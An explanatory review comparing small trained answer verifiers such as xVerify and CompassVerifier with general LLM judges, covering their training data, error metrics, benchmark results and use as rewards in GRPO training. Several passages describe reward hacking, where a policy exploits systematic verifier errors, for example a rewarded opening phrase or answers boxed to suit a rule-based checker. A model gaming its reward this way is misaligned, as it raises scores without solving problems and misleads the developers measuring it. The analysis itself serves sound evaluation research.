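# Small trained answer verifiers compared with general LLM judges, in accuracy and as rewards for reinforcement learning

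## How answers are checked and how the two verifiers were trained

An answer verifier is a program or language model that checks whether a response to a question matches a known correct answer. Developers use verifiers to score language models on benchmarks with thousands of questions, which are too many to mark by hand. They also use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a verifier's mistakes affect what the model learns as well as its score.

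*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) present small language models, of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained only to compare responses with reference answers. Both papers report that these models judge at least as accurately as much larger general models and work well as a source of reward. This accuracy does not necessarily make them harder to fool, because a verifier can score well on ordinary responses and still accept a strange one. A model under training will drift towards strange responses if they earn reward.

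### The task

A verifier takes a question q, a response r and a reference answer a. Chen and colleagues define the task as a function E(q, r, a) that equals 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They split it into extracting the final answer from the response and then testing whether that answer is equivalent to the reference.

Finding the final answer in a response is difficult because reasoning models write at length, try out intermediate results, and sometimes change an answer they had settled on, so the last number may not be the answer. Checking whether it matches the answer key is also difficult, because one answer can be written in many ways. A program that compares strings will not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Chen and colleagues give the examples of "alpha" and α, "one hundred" and 100, and 1000 and 10³. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet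 Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3. A programmer can write a rule for any of these cases, but has to anticipate the case first.

The verifiers check only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument counts as correct. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their verifier. The verifiers also require a reference answer, which rules out essays, most proofs and anything else without a single checkable result.

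### Three ways of checking

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer by pattern matching, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. Both teams use Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face, for comparison. Such programs are fast, need little compute and return the same verdict every time, but they can fail when an answer is written in a different format from the reference. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that open-source checkers often miss equivalent answers in several widely used maths datasets. Results also depend heavily on a checker's settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all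 mathematically identical to the reference.

A general LLM judge is an ordinary large language model prompted to decide whether a response matches the reference answer. Liu and colleagues prompted general models to treat the reference as always correct, ignore errors in the reasoning, and reply with a single letter. Such a judge can handle unforeseen formats because it goes by meaning. However, it requires running a large model for every response, and its verdicts change with the wording of the prompt. Liu and colleagues could not find one prompt that worked on all their datasets, and they had to write a special one in Chinese for a Chinese question set.

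A trained verifier is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples) only for this comparison. Its developers hope to keep the flexibility of a general judge in a much smaller model. A discriminative verifier outputs its verdict directly, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning first, which takes more time and creates more opportunities for error.

### Counting errors

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Suppose a test set holds 100 responses, 40 of them correct, and the verifier accepts 35, of which 30 are correct. It has made 5 false positives and 10 false negatives, so its accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 85%.

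Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 30 out of 35, or 86%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 80%. The reason for reporting F1 beside accuracy is that accuracy flatters a lazy verifier when the classes are uneven. On these 100 responses a verifier that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 60% and an F1 of zero.

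The error rates within each class are more useful for training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts (5 of 60, or 8.3%), and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects (10 of 40, or 25%). Unlike precision and F1, these rates do not change merely because a test set contains more wrong responses.

### From verdict to reward

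Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the verdict as a training signal. The model under training, known as the policy, writes several responses to the same question. The verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely. The algorithm in both papers is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each response relative to the others in its group. In its standard form, the score of response i, called its advantage, is

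A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take a group of eight responses, two of them correct. With no verifier errors the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single error changes the picture:

| Verdicts on the group | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
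|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 | – | – | −0.58 |
| One wrong response accepted | +1.29 | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct response rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |

After a false positive, the algorithm reinforces the wrong response exactly as much as the two correct ones. After a false negative, it discourages a correct response along with the six wrong ones. It also reinforces the other correct response more than it would have without the error, because accepted responses are rarer.

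Verifier errors do the most damage on hard questions. If only one of eight responses is correct and the verifier rejects it, every reward in the group is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If all eight are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, with no correct response to offset it.

Over many questions, the two error rates combine into one number. A correct response earns an expected reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, while a wrong response earns an expected reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference between them is

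J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

Subtracting the group mean removes whatever reward correct and wrong responses have in common, leaving only this difference to learn from. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero they favour wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi trace the use of J in this setting to *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues. Its mathematical model of GRPO predicts that learning speed is proportional to J while J is positive, and that learning collapses once J turns negative. The proportionality is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the mean without also dividing by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor. Liu and colleagues left out the division in their training runs.

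Gupta and Joshi quote error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 10.4%. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J = 0.896. A verifier based on a language model had rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, which gives J = 0.502. By this measure, the language model provides a little over half as much signal as the rule-based checker on the kind of question the checker was designed for.

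However, J only describes errors that depend on nothing in the response except whether it is correct. Some verifiers make systematic errors, such as rejecting every answer in decimal form or accepting any response with a certain opening phrase. The policy can harmlessly learn to avoid decimals, but learning to produce the phrase would earn it reward for wrong answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward by exploiting verifier errors instead of solving more problems, and J does not measure that risk. Even for random errors, J is only an approximation. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code-generation experiments of Rad and colleagues, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

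### How Chen and colleagues trained xVerify

Chen and colleagues, who developed xVerify, come from two units of China Telecom, the Shanghai company MemTensor, Nankai University and Peking University. They first ran 19 language models on 24 datasets, mostly in Chinese and English, using eight prompt formats that differed in whether they included worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning or prescribed a form for the answer. This produced 191,600 responses to multiple-choice, maths, short-answer and classification questions (a typical classification question asks whether a product review is positive or negative). The training set draws on 15 of the models and 17 of the datasets, and the team kept the others for a test on unfamiliar material.

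Most of the labels come from GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. It judged every response twice, using two different prompts that both asked for reasoning before the verdict. Human annotators checked every item in the test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder maths problems and the cases where GPT-4o's two verdicts disagreed. So if GPT-4o made the same mistake twice on an easier question, the wrong label stayed in the training data. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models whose responses it labelled. Liu and colleagues describe xVerify as a distillation of GPT-4o, meaning that a small model learns to reproduce a large one's behaviour. That description fits most of the data, though human annotators corrected labels where GPT-4o was least reliable.

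The annotators followed written rules, including some for cases that are hard to judge. If a response gives the right option letter but quotes the text of a different option, it counts as wrong because the text takes precedence over the letter. If a response changes its answer, the last answer counts, and if it has no final answer, it is wrong. A response unrelated to the question is wrong even if it contains the correct answer.

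Chen and colleagues then enlarged the set from 36,941 to 43,204 items by varying the surface of existing ones:

- In multiple-choice questions they replaced option letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, and added or removed irrelevant options.
- For maths questions GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of an answer. For π/2 − 2α, for example, one such form is "0.5 * pi - 2 * alpha".
- They rewrote the sentence that states the final answer, combining 20 phrasings, 18 ways of wrapping the answer in symbols and 5 kinds of separator.

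They fine-tuned 14 existing models on this data, from five families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2, GLM-4 and Phi-4) and ranging from 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters. They made one pass over the data with QLoRA, which saves memory by freezing a compressed copy of the model and training a small set of added weights. Each fine-tuned model's name gives the size and type of the original model. For example, xVerify-0.5B-I comes from a 0.5B "Instruct" model, and xVerify-9B-C comes from a 9B "Chat" model.

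Every xVerify model is a discriminative model that takes the question, the response and the reference answer and outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect", which keeps it fast. In a timing test with 200 responses per question type, all the xVerify models averaged under 100 seconds, and every other judge model run locally took longer.

### How Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier

CompassVerifier comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Macau. Liu and colleagues started from a larger pool, over 1.3 million responses from 53 models, and discarded most of it. Three Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B judged each response without written reasoning, and the team dropped items on which they agreed as too easy to be useful for training. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model, then judged the remaining items with reasoning, under several prompts. Items on which its verdicts agreed became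 the base training set of 54,420, while items still in dispute went to human annotators and supplied most of the test set, VerifierBench. As with xVerify, a general LLM judge supplied most of the basic labels, but CompassVerifier's examples are ones that smaller judges disagreed on.

Two further batches bring the total to 96,832 items. The first contains 18,118 items on formulas. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in one to three equivalent forms, an algebra program checked whether each was equivalent, and experts reviewed a sample. The second contains 24,294 items based on judge models' errors. Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled responses and recorded why judge models had misjudged them. The team grouped these reasons into recurring patterns and had DeepSeek-V3 generate new examples from 34 templates.

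The right verdict can depend heavily on the wording of the question. If the question asks for a simplified formula, an unsimplified one is incorrect even if it is mathematically equal to the reference answer. Judges normally accept it, which produces a false positive. False negatives occur when the reference lists several acceptable answers and the question asks for only one. Judges tend to reject a response that gives just one of them, although it is correct.

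A third technique varies the prompts and responses. The team paraphrased and restructured the judging instructions so that the verifier would not depend on one wording. In responses from reasoning models, they also cut parts of the written thinking or removed the tags that mark it, while keeping the verdict the same.

Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of three Qwen2.5 models, at 3B, 7B and 32B, in one pass over the data. The verifiers return one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect or invalid. "Invalid" covers responses that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer, and items whose question or reference answer is defective. According to the project page, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *CompassVerifier* (2025), the models also have a reasoning mode for complex problems. The team trained them for it by mixing prompts for direct verdicts with prompts for step-by-step analysis. CompassVerifier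 can therefore give its verdict directly, as a discriminative verifier, or after a written analysis, as a generative one. The team's own accuracy tests use the direct form.

The two teams define a correct answer slightly differently. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to accept any final answer that is mathematically equivalent to the reference, with no exception for questions that ask for simplification. They also accepted a response cut off during a final check if it had already given a clear answer, whereas Liu and colleagues class clearly truncated responses as invalid. On such items, an xVerify model can follow its training perfectly and still lose points on VerifierBench, so part of any gap between the two verifiers there reflects different marking rules rather than skill.

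## Accuracy on labelled answers

Chen and colleagues tested xVerify on two sets of labelled responses. The first holds 6,122 responses from the same models and datasets as the training data. The second holds 6,468 responses to questions from seven datasets absent from the training data, and some of these responses come from four models that were also absent from it. The table gives F1 over all question types.

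| Method | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 96.69 | 95.29 |
| xVerify-7B-I | 97.41 | 96.22 |
| xVerify-14B-Ia | 97.06 | 96.53 |
| GPT-4o | 96.25 | 96.03 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 96.85 | 95.79 |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 91.67 | 91.90 |
| Prometheus-8x7B | 74.57 | 74.51 |
| Best rule-based checker | 74.90 | 65.74 |

The best xVerify model slightly outperforms GPT-4o, the only general model in this comparison. Its F1 is higher than the better of GPT-4o's two settings by 0.56 points on familiar datasets and 0.50 on unseen ones. The lead on unseen datasets is 0.47 points in accuracy, or about 30 of 6,468 responses. The 0.5B xVerify model falls slightly behind GPT-4o on unseen datasets, mostly because of maths, where its F1 is 80.0 and GPT-4o's is 87.9. It is slightly ahead on multiple-choice and classification questions. If these figures hold elsewhere,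 the main gain is lower cost, because a very small model performs roughly as well as GPT-4o.

xVerify leads the other methods by much more, but they are less suited to the task. Prometheus and CompassJudger are judge models fine-tuned to grade or compare responses in general, and Chen and colleagues write that most such models suit subjective scoring better than yes-or-no verdicts. Math-Verify has an overall F1 of only 45.6 on the familiar datasets, but that average includes multiple-choice and classification questions, which it was not designed for. On maths alone it scores 82.6, against 95.9 for xVerify-7B-I. On unseen maths questions, Math-Verify scores 64.2 and xVerify-7B-I scores 87.9.

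The way the responses were labelled favours GPT-4o and xVerify. GPT-4o labelled every response before human annotators checked it, and xVerify learned mostly from GPT-4o's labels. Any GPT-4o mistake that the annotators missed would count in favour of these two and against every other method.

### How Liu and colleagues chose the VerifierBench items

VerifierBench is much harder because Liu and colleagues built it mainly from items still in dispute after the three Qwen2.5 models and then DeepSeek-V3 had judged them. For three maths datasets, Math-Verify also judged the items alongside the Qwen2.5 models.

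After a script removed duplicates, human annotators labelled about 5,000 of the disputed items. The team excluded proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance. Most of the disputed responses were wrong, so the team also removed near-duplicates among the wrong ones to balance the classes.

The resulting set has 2,817 items, of which 1,092 are correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid. Scores on this set measure how well a verifier judges disputed answers. They are a poor guide to how often it errs on ordinary responses, because the first stage removed most responses, which were easy to judge.

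The selection also limits the measured accuracy of the models that did the filtering. When three models give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on the items kept cannot exceed two thirds, however accurate they are on the full pool. Weighting Liu and colleagues' scores by the size of each subject area gives accuracies of about 57%, 56% and 62% for the three Qwen2.5 models, compared with 61% for a verifier that rejected every answer.

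Liu and colleagues report that CompassVerifier-7B beats the original Qwen2.5-7B by 41.3 points of F1, but Qwen2.5-7B was one of the three filters used to select the items, so much of that gap comes from the selection. DeepSeek-V3 is at a similar disadvantage, because the annotators received only items on which its own verdicts had conflicted. Comparisons with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and xVerify are fairer, because these models took no part in the filtering.

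CompassVerifier also had an advantage on VerifierBench, because part of its training data was based on error patterns that annotators noted while building the benchmark. Liu and colleagues made sure that no item appears in both the training and test sets, but the training still targeted the kinds of mistakes that the test contains.

### Results on VerifierBench

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues counted invalid responses as incorrect and averaged F1 over four subject areas. CompassVerifier scores 80.4 at 3B, 83.4 at 7B and 87.7 at 32B. DeepSeek-V3 scores 70.3, GPT-4.1 69.8 and GPT-4o 59.1. The three xVerify models tested, which range from 0.5B to 9B, score between 69.1 and 70.4. xVerify roughly ties with the best general models on this set too, and CompassVerifier leads both by at least ten points.

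The lead varies a great deal with the type of answer (F1):

| Answer type | Items | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | xVerify-8B-I | CompassVerifier-7B | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Sequence | 468 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 67.1 | 74.6 |
| Number | 434 | 31.6 | 48.9 | 36.3 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| Short text | 354 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 28.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
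| Formula | 343 | 22.9 | 39.3 | 24.8 | 61.2 | 71.4 |
| Several sub-questions | 281 | 44.7 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 75.0 | 89.2 |
| Yes/no | 46 | 80.0 | 56.4 | 71.1 | 91.7 | 95.8 |

Verifiers make few errors on multiple-choice answers, where even xVerify-0.5B-I scores 96.6. CompassVerifier-32B scores lowest on formulas and sequences, and only slightly higher on numbers. Every element of a sequence has to match, so a single error makes the whole answer wrong.

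The formula scores also show which way the general models err. Accuracy and F1 together fix the share of all items that a judge correctly accepted:

share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

CompassVerifier-32B correctly accepted 25% of the formula responses, so at least a quarter of them are correct. GPT-4.1 correctly accepted under 5%, which means it rejected more than four out of five correct formulas. This is the opposite of the tendency to accept too much that Liu and colleagues suspected in language-model judges because most disputed responses were wrong.

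One likely cause is that every model in this test had to give its verdict without reasoning first. Deciding whether two long expressions are equal is hard without working through the algebra, and CompassVerifier had trained on thousands of such comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 used reasoning when it labelled much of CompassVerifier's training data, but not in the test. Liu and colleagues' comparison is fair for users who need fast verdicts, but it understates what a general model can do when it can reason first.

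A separate test asked for all three verdicts, including "invalid", and was scored by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for each class. CompassVerifier-32B scored 88.3, GPT-4.1 67.8 and DeepSeek-V3 60.9. Liu and colleagues found that general models often missed responses that were repetitive or cut off. xVerify has no "invalid" verdict and was not tested.

The team also retrained CompassVerifier-7B without one or both of its two main batches of extra data. The basic training set alone gives an F1 of 79.8. Adding only the formula examples raises it to 82.8, adding only the error-based examples raises it to 82.0, and adding both raises it to 83.4. The benefits of the two batches overlap, since the separate gains of 3.0 and 2.2 points total more than the joint gain of 3.6. The model has most of its lead over GPT-4.1 without either batch.

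### An outside test on ordinary and disputed responses

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both verifiers and a wide range of general models. Its main set has 2,000 responses, one correct and one wrong for each of 1,000 questions. At least two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements.

VerifyBench-Hard, the second set, contains 1,000 responses on which five general models split three to two. Because of this split, those five models cannot average more than 60% accuracy, and they do average about 60%. VerifierBench has the same kind of ceiling. Rejecting every response would score 70.9%, because 709 are wrong. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

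| Verifier | Ordinary responses | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85 | 87.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.15 | 86.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.75 | 79.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.00 | 70.90 |
| GPT-4o | 93.15 | 72.60 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55 | 87.90 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 91.75 | 85.90 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 91.95 | 83.10 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 82.50 | 78.10 |
| Math-Verify | 66.95 | 76.00 |

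On ordinary responses, the trained verifiers have no lead. Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, beats both xVerify-8B-I and CompassVerifier-7B by two points. xVerify-0.5B-I trails GPT-4o by more than ten points, although the two were within a point in Chen and colleagues' tests. The mix of questions may explain part of this difference, because over half of the responses concern maths, where the small model was already weak.

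On the disputed responses, the order reverses, and most general models score below the trained verifiers. CompassVerifier-7B beats Qwen3-8B by 15 points and GPT-4o by 13, though GPT-4o was not one of the models used to filter the responses. Only the reasoning models keep up, with gpt-oss-120b tying CompassVerifier-32B and DeepSeek-R1 close behind. DeepSeek-R1 beats DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length by default, by 6.9 points on the disputed responses but only 0.4 on ordinary ones. If reasoning helps as much on VerifierBench, banning it there lowered the general judges' scores by several points.

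CompassVerifier-32B does best on multiple-choice questions, which make up 43% of VerifyBench-Hard. It scores 95.6% on them, compared with 92.6% for gpt-oss-120b. On numerical answers, CompassVerifier-32B scores 80.6%, behind gpt-oss-120b (84.1%) and Math-Verify (84.5%).

### The effect of the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested models on VerifyBench-Hard with two prompt setups. In the first, xVerify and the Tencent RLVR verifier, a 7B model from Su and colleagues at Tencent, each used their own prompt, while every other model used CompassVerifier's. CompassVerifier-32B reached 89.7% accuracy and an F1 of 81.1, compared with 81.8% and 62.2 for DeepSeek-V3.

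In the second run, every model used the benchmark's own prompt. CompassVerifier-32B fell to 86.8% accuracy and an F1 of 74.3, and its F1 lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrank from 19 points to 13. xVerify and the Tencent RLVR verifier stopped following the instructions and got no score. This shows that some trained verifiers have learned the task narrowly, though the problem doesn't affect users who keep to the prompt supplied with the verifier.

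Yan and colleagues report figures for xVerify-8B-I within 0.1 points of Liu and colleagues', but figures about two to three points lower for the three CompassVerifier models. The Tencent RLVR verifier scores 82.4% in one paper and 72.2% in the other, so differences of a few points between papers deserve little weight.

### Accuracy against recall in the sciences

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a different benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, with 3,989 university-level and competition questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered each question once, and experts labelled each answer, marking 45% correct. The answers were not filtered by disagreement between judges. The paper tests xVerify but not CompassVerifier, and uses xVerify's prompt for all models.

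The three Qwen2.5 models used to filter VerifierBench score between 83.5% and 85.3% here when they see the full response and can write at most eight tokens (word fragments). xVerify-8B-I scores 90.0%, which is 6.5 points above Qwen2.5-7B. On VerifierBench, its lead in accuracy is 23 points. The filtering is the most likely reason for the larger gap on VerifierBench, but the questions and prompts also differ, so it may not explain the whole difference.

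With the eight-token limit, xVerify-9B-C has the highest accuracy, at 91.0%. The general models accept more of the correct responses, with Qwen2.5-7B reaching a recall of 93.7%. Reasoning models cannot finish within eight tokens, so they produce no verdict. When Li and colleagues raised the limit to about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached an accuracy of 91.1% and a recall of 93.7%, compared with 90.9% and 88.7% for xVerify-9B-C. The larger Qwen3-32B scored only 84.7% at the higher limit.

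The recall figure for xVerify-9B-C is uncertain. In every subject, the recall values of xVerify-0.5B-I and xVerify-9B-C are swapped between the tables for short and long outputs. xVerify writes a single word in both cases, so the swap is almost certainly a copying error, and the true figure for xVerify-9B-C is either 88.7% or 84.8%.

The conclusion is nearly the same whichever value is right. With 45% of the responses correct, the higher value implies that xVerify-9B-C accepts about 7% of wrong responses and rejects 11% of correct ones. Qwen3-14B accepts 11% of wrong responses and rejects 6% of correct ones. J, the measure of training signal, is therefore about 0.81 for xVerify-9B-C and 0.83 for Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues' best general model matches their best trained verifier in accuracy, though most of their results fit their conclusion that trained verifiers have higher accuracy and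 general models have higher recall.

Maths is again the weak subject. The xVerify models accept only 54% to 65% of correct maths responses, while Qwen3-14B accepts 80%.

### Answers that a rule-based checker did not accept

A trained verifier can also check the answers that a rule-based checker does not accept, so its accuracy on those answers matters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured this accuracy on four maths datasets. It used only those responses from a 32B reasoning model that Math-Verify had not accepted. About 17% of them were correct.

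| Verifier | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | General, reasoning | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Trained, discriminative | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Trained, discriminative | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Trained, generative | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The trained verifiers do well in Huang and colleagues' comparison, even though the general models were allowed to reason. xVerify-3B-Ia recovers 78% of the correct answers that Math-Verify missed, against 59% for the best general model, which is more than twice its size. This is good evidence for training at small sizes, but it doesn't show how trained verifiers compare with larger general models, because the comparison included none above 7B.

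Two details of the set-up favour the trained models. Their prompt included the original question as extra context, and Huang and colleagues describe this improvement only for the trained models. The labels came from GPT-4o, whose judgements xVerify had learned to reproduce. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses (F1 of 0.98), but that sample was not limited to the difficult remaining responses.

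The ranking of the trained verifiers also changes from test to test. Ma and colleagues' general-verifier ranks first on Huang and colleagues' leftovers. With xVerify's prompt, it is 79.0% accurate on Li and colleagues' science questions, nearly 12 points below xVerify-9B-C.

### Newer general models

All the general judges compared here date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show whether trained verifiers still have any lead over the general models of 2026. Results on VerifyBench-Hard suggest that the lead is shrinking. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 72.6%, while gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, ties with the best trained verifier. A trained verifier can still match a larger general model on disputed responses, where CompassVerifier-3B scores 84.6% and gpt-oss-20b scores 84.3%. On ordinary responses, gpt-oss-20b leads by almost five points.

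General judges can also improve without any training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task in which a general model compares two attempts by a software agent without a reference answer. Averaging 16 evaluations by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its accuracy at picking the successful attempt from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging might also help a judge that compares answers with a reference, but 16 evaluations would cost 16 times as much per response.

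## Results when verifiers supply the training reward

Both teams trained a model several times and changed only the verifier that supplied the reward. Such runs test whether a more accurate verifier leads to a better model.

### xVerify compared with Math-Verify

Chen and colleagues added their experiment in a December 2025 revision. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using GRPO with either xVerify-7B-I or Math-Verify as the reward. The 20,400 training questions come in equal parts from six datasets: two cover maths, and the other four cover multiple-choice exams, reading comprehension, science and news classification. Human annotators marked the trained models' answers on seven test sets, so the final scores do not depend on either verifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

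| Test set | Qwen, Math-Verify | Qwen, xVerify | Llama, Math-Verify | Llama, xVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 52.0 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| GPQA | 41.2 | 39.6 | 32.4 | 34.4 |
| MATH-500 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| DROP | 84.8 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| Amazon | 96.0 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| CMMLU | 88.0 | 88.4 | 58.0 | 59.6 |
| CHID | 64.0 | 63.6 | 42.4 | 44.8 |
| Average | 72.2 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 61.2 |

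xVerify leads by 0.8 points with both policies, but single test sets go both ways. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, xVerify gives the worse result for Qwen and the better one for Llama. Six of the seven sets have only 250 questions each. With sets this small, each average has a standard error of about one point, so a lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins. They call the experiment a proof of concept and suggest that the limited capacity of the policies kept the gain small. They did not try a general LLM judge as the reward, so their experiment cannot show whether a trained verifier produces better models than a general one.

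Both rewards raised the averages well above those of the untrained models (54.6% for Qwen and 57.2% for Llama), but that improvement is weak evidence that the rewards were accurate. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.8% on GPQA, which is worse than guessing among four options, and 39.6% on MATH-500, where Huang and colleagues measured 64.6%. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to state an answer clearly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Comparisons between rewards are therefore more informative than comparisons with the untrained model.

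Math-Verify came surprisingly close, given that two thirds of the training questions were not maths. In Chen and colleagues' accuracy tests, its F1 was 5.9 on multiple-choice questions and zero on classification. The policy probably adapted to the checker. Chen and colleagues observed that the policy consistently put its answers in \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that Math-Verify recognises. They call this reward hacking, but the answer in the box still has to be right. Once the policy has adopted the format, many of Math-Verify's false negatives disappear, along with much of xVerify's advantage.

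Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy starts higher and levels off sooner with xVerify than with Math-Verify. However, both runs begin from the same untrained policy, so learning cannot explain the initial difference. Each verifier may simply have scored its own run, with Math-Verify rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

### CompassVerifier compared with general judges

Liu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, because they also used general judges as rewards. They removed every problem with an integer answer from Open-S1, a set of difficult maths problems, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the rest. They made two passes over the data, with eight responses per question. The test scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem, marked by Math-Verify. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of a US maths competition.

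| Source of reward | F1 on VerifierBench | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify | – | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Tencent RLVR verifier (7B) | 67.1 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6 | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.2 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 83.4 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 87.7 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

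CompassVerifier-7B scores 41 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench, but the policy trained with it as the reward scores only 0.6 to 1.9 points higher. VerifierBench scores also don't predict well how the other verifiers rank as rewards. The Tencent RLVR verifier has a higher F1 than both general judges, yet the policy trained with it does worse than the one trained with Qwen3-14B on all three tests.

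Qwen2.5-32B, a general LLM not trained as a verifier, achieves most of CompassVerifier-7B's gain over Math-Verify. On AIME24, training with rewards from CompassVerifier-7B gives a score 12.3 points higher than training with Math-Verify, and Qwen2.5-32B gives one 10.7 points higher. On MATH-500, the gains are 19.1 and 18.5 points, respectively.

The small leads over the general judges may not be real. Each edition of AIME has 30 problems, and even with 32 attempts at each, chance variation between attempts can produce a standard error of up to 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues report no random seeds, repeated runs or confidence intervals. CompassVerifier-7B leads both general judges on all three tests, but its scores all come from a single trained policy, so one lucky training run could have raised all three. Liu and colleagues also write that CompassVerifier makes training converge faster, but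 they give only final scores.

The experiment leaves out xVerify and the original Qwen2.5-7B, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to make CompassVerifier-7B. Without the original model, the experiment does not isolate the effect of that fine-tuning. The result suggests that a small trained verifier can reduce compute, since a 7B verifier did at least as well as general judges of 14B and 32B. Neither team reports how much time its verifier added to training.

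### Why a large lead in accuracy shrinks in training

VerifierBench consists mainly of disputed responses, but a policy in training also produces many responses that are easy to judge. The first group of judges disagreed on every item in Liu and colleagues' basic training set and every item sent to annotators. Together, these items make up about 4.5% of the original pool. The true share of disputed responses is higher, because the team discarded an unreported number of duplicates and defective items.

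CompassVerifier-7B is 87.5% accurate on VerifierBench and Qwen2.5-32B is 63.8% accurate, a gap of 23.7 points. If the same gap holds on disputed training responses and the two verifiers are equally accurate on the rest, the gap over all responses is about 1.2 points when 5% are disputed and under 5 points when 20% are. The gap may still matter on hard questions, where errors harm training most.

Huang and colleagues also found that the trained verifier's lead shrinks when all responses are counted. On the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, xVerify-3B-Ia leads the general model Qwen2.5-7B by 27 points in recall. On all responses, its lead is under three points, and both models have a precision of at least 97.9% on every dataset.

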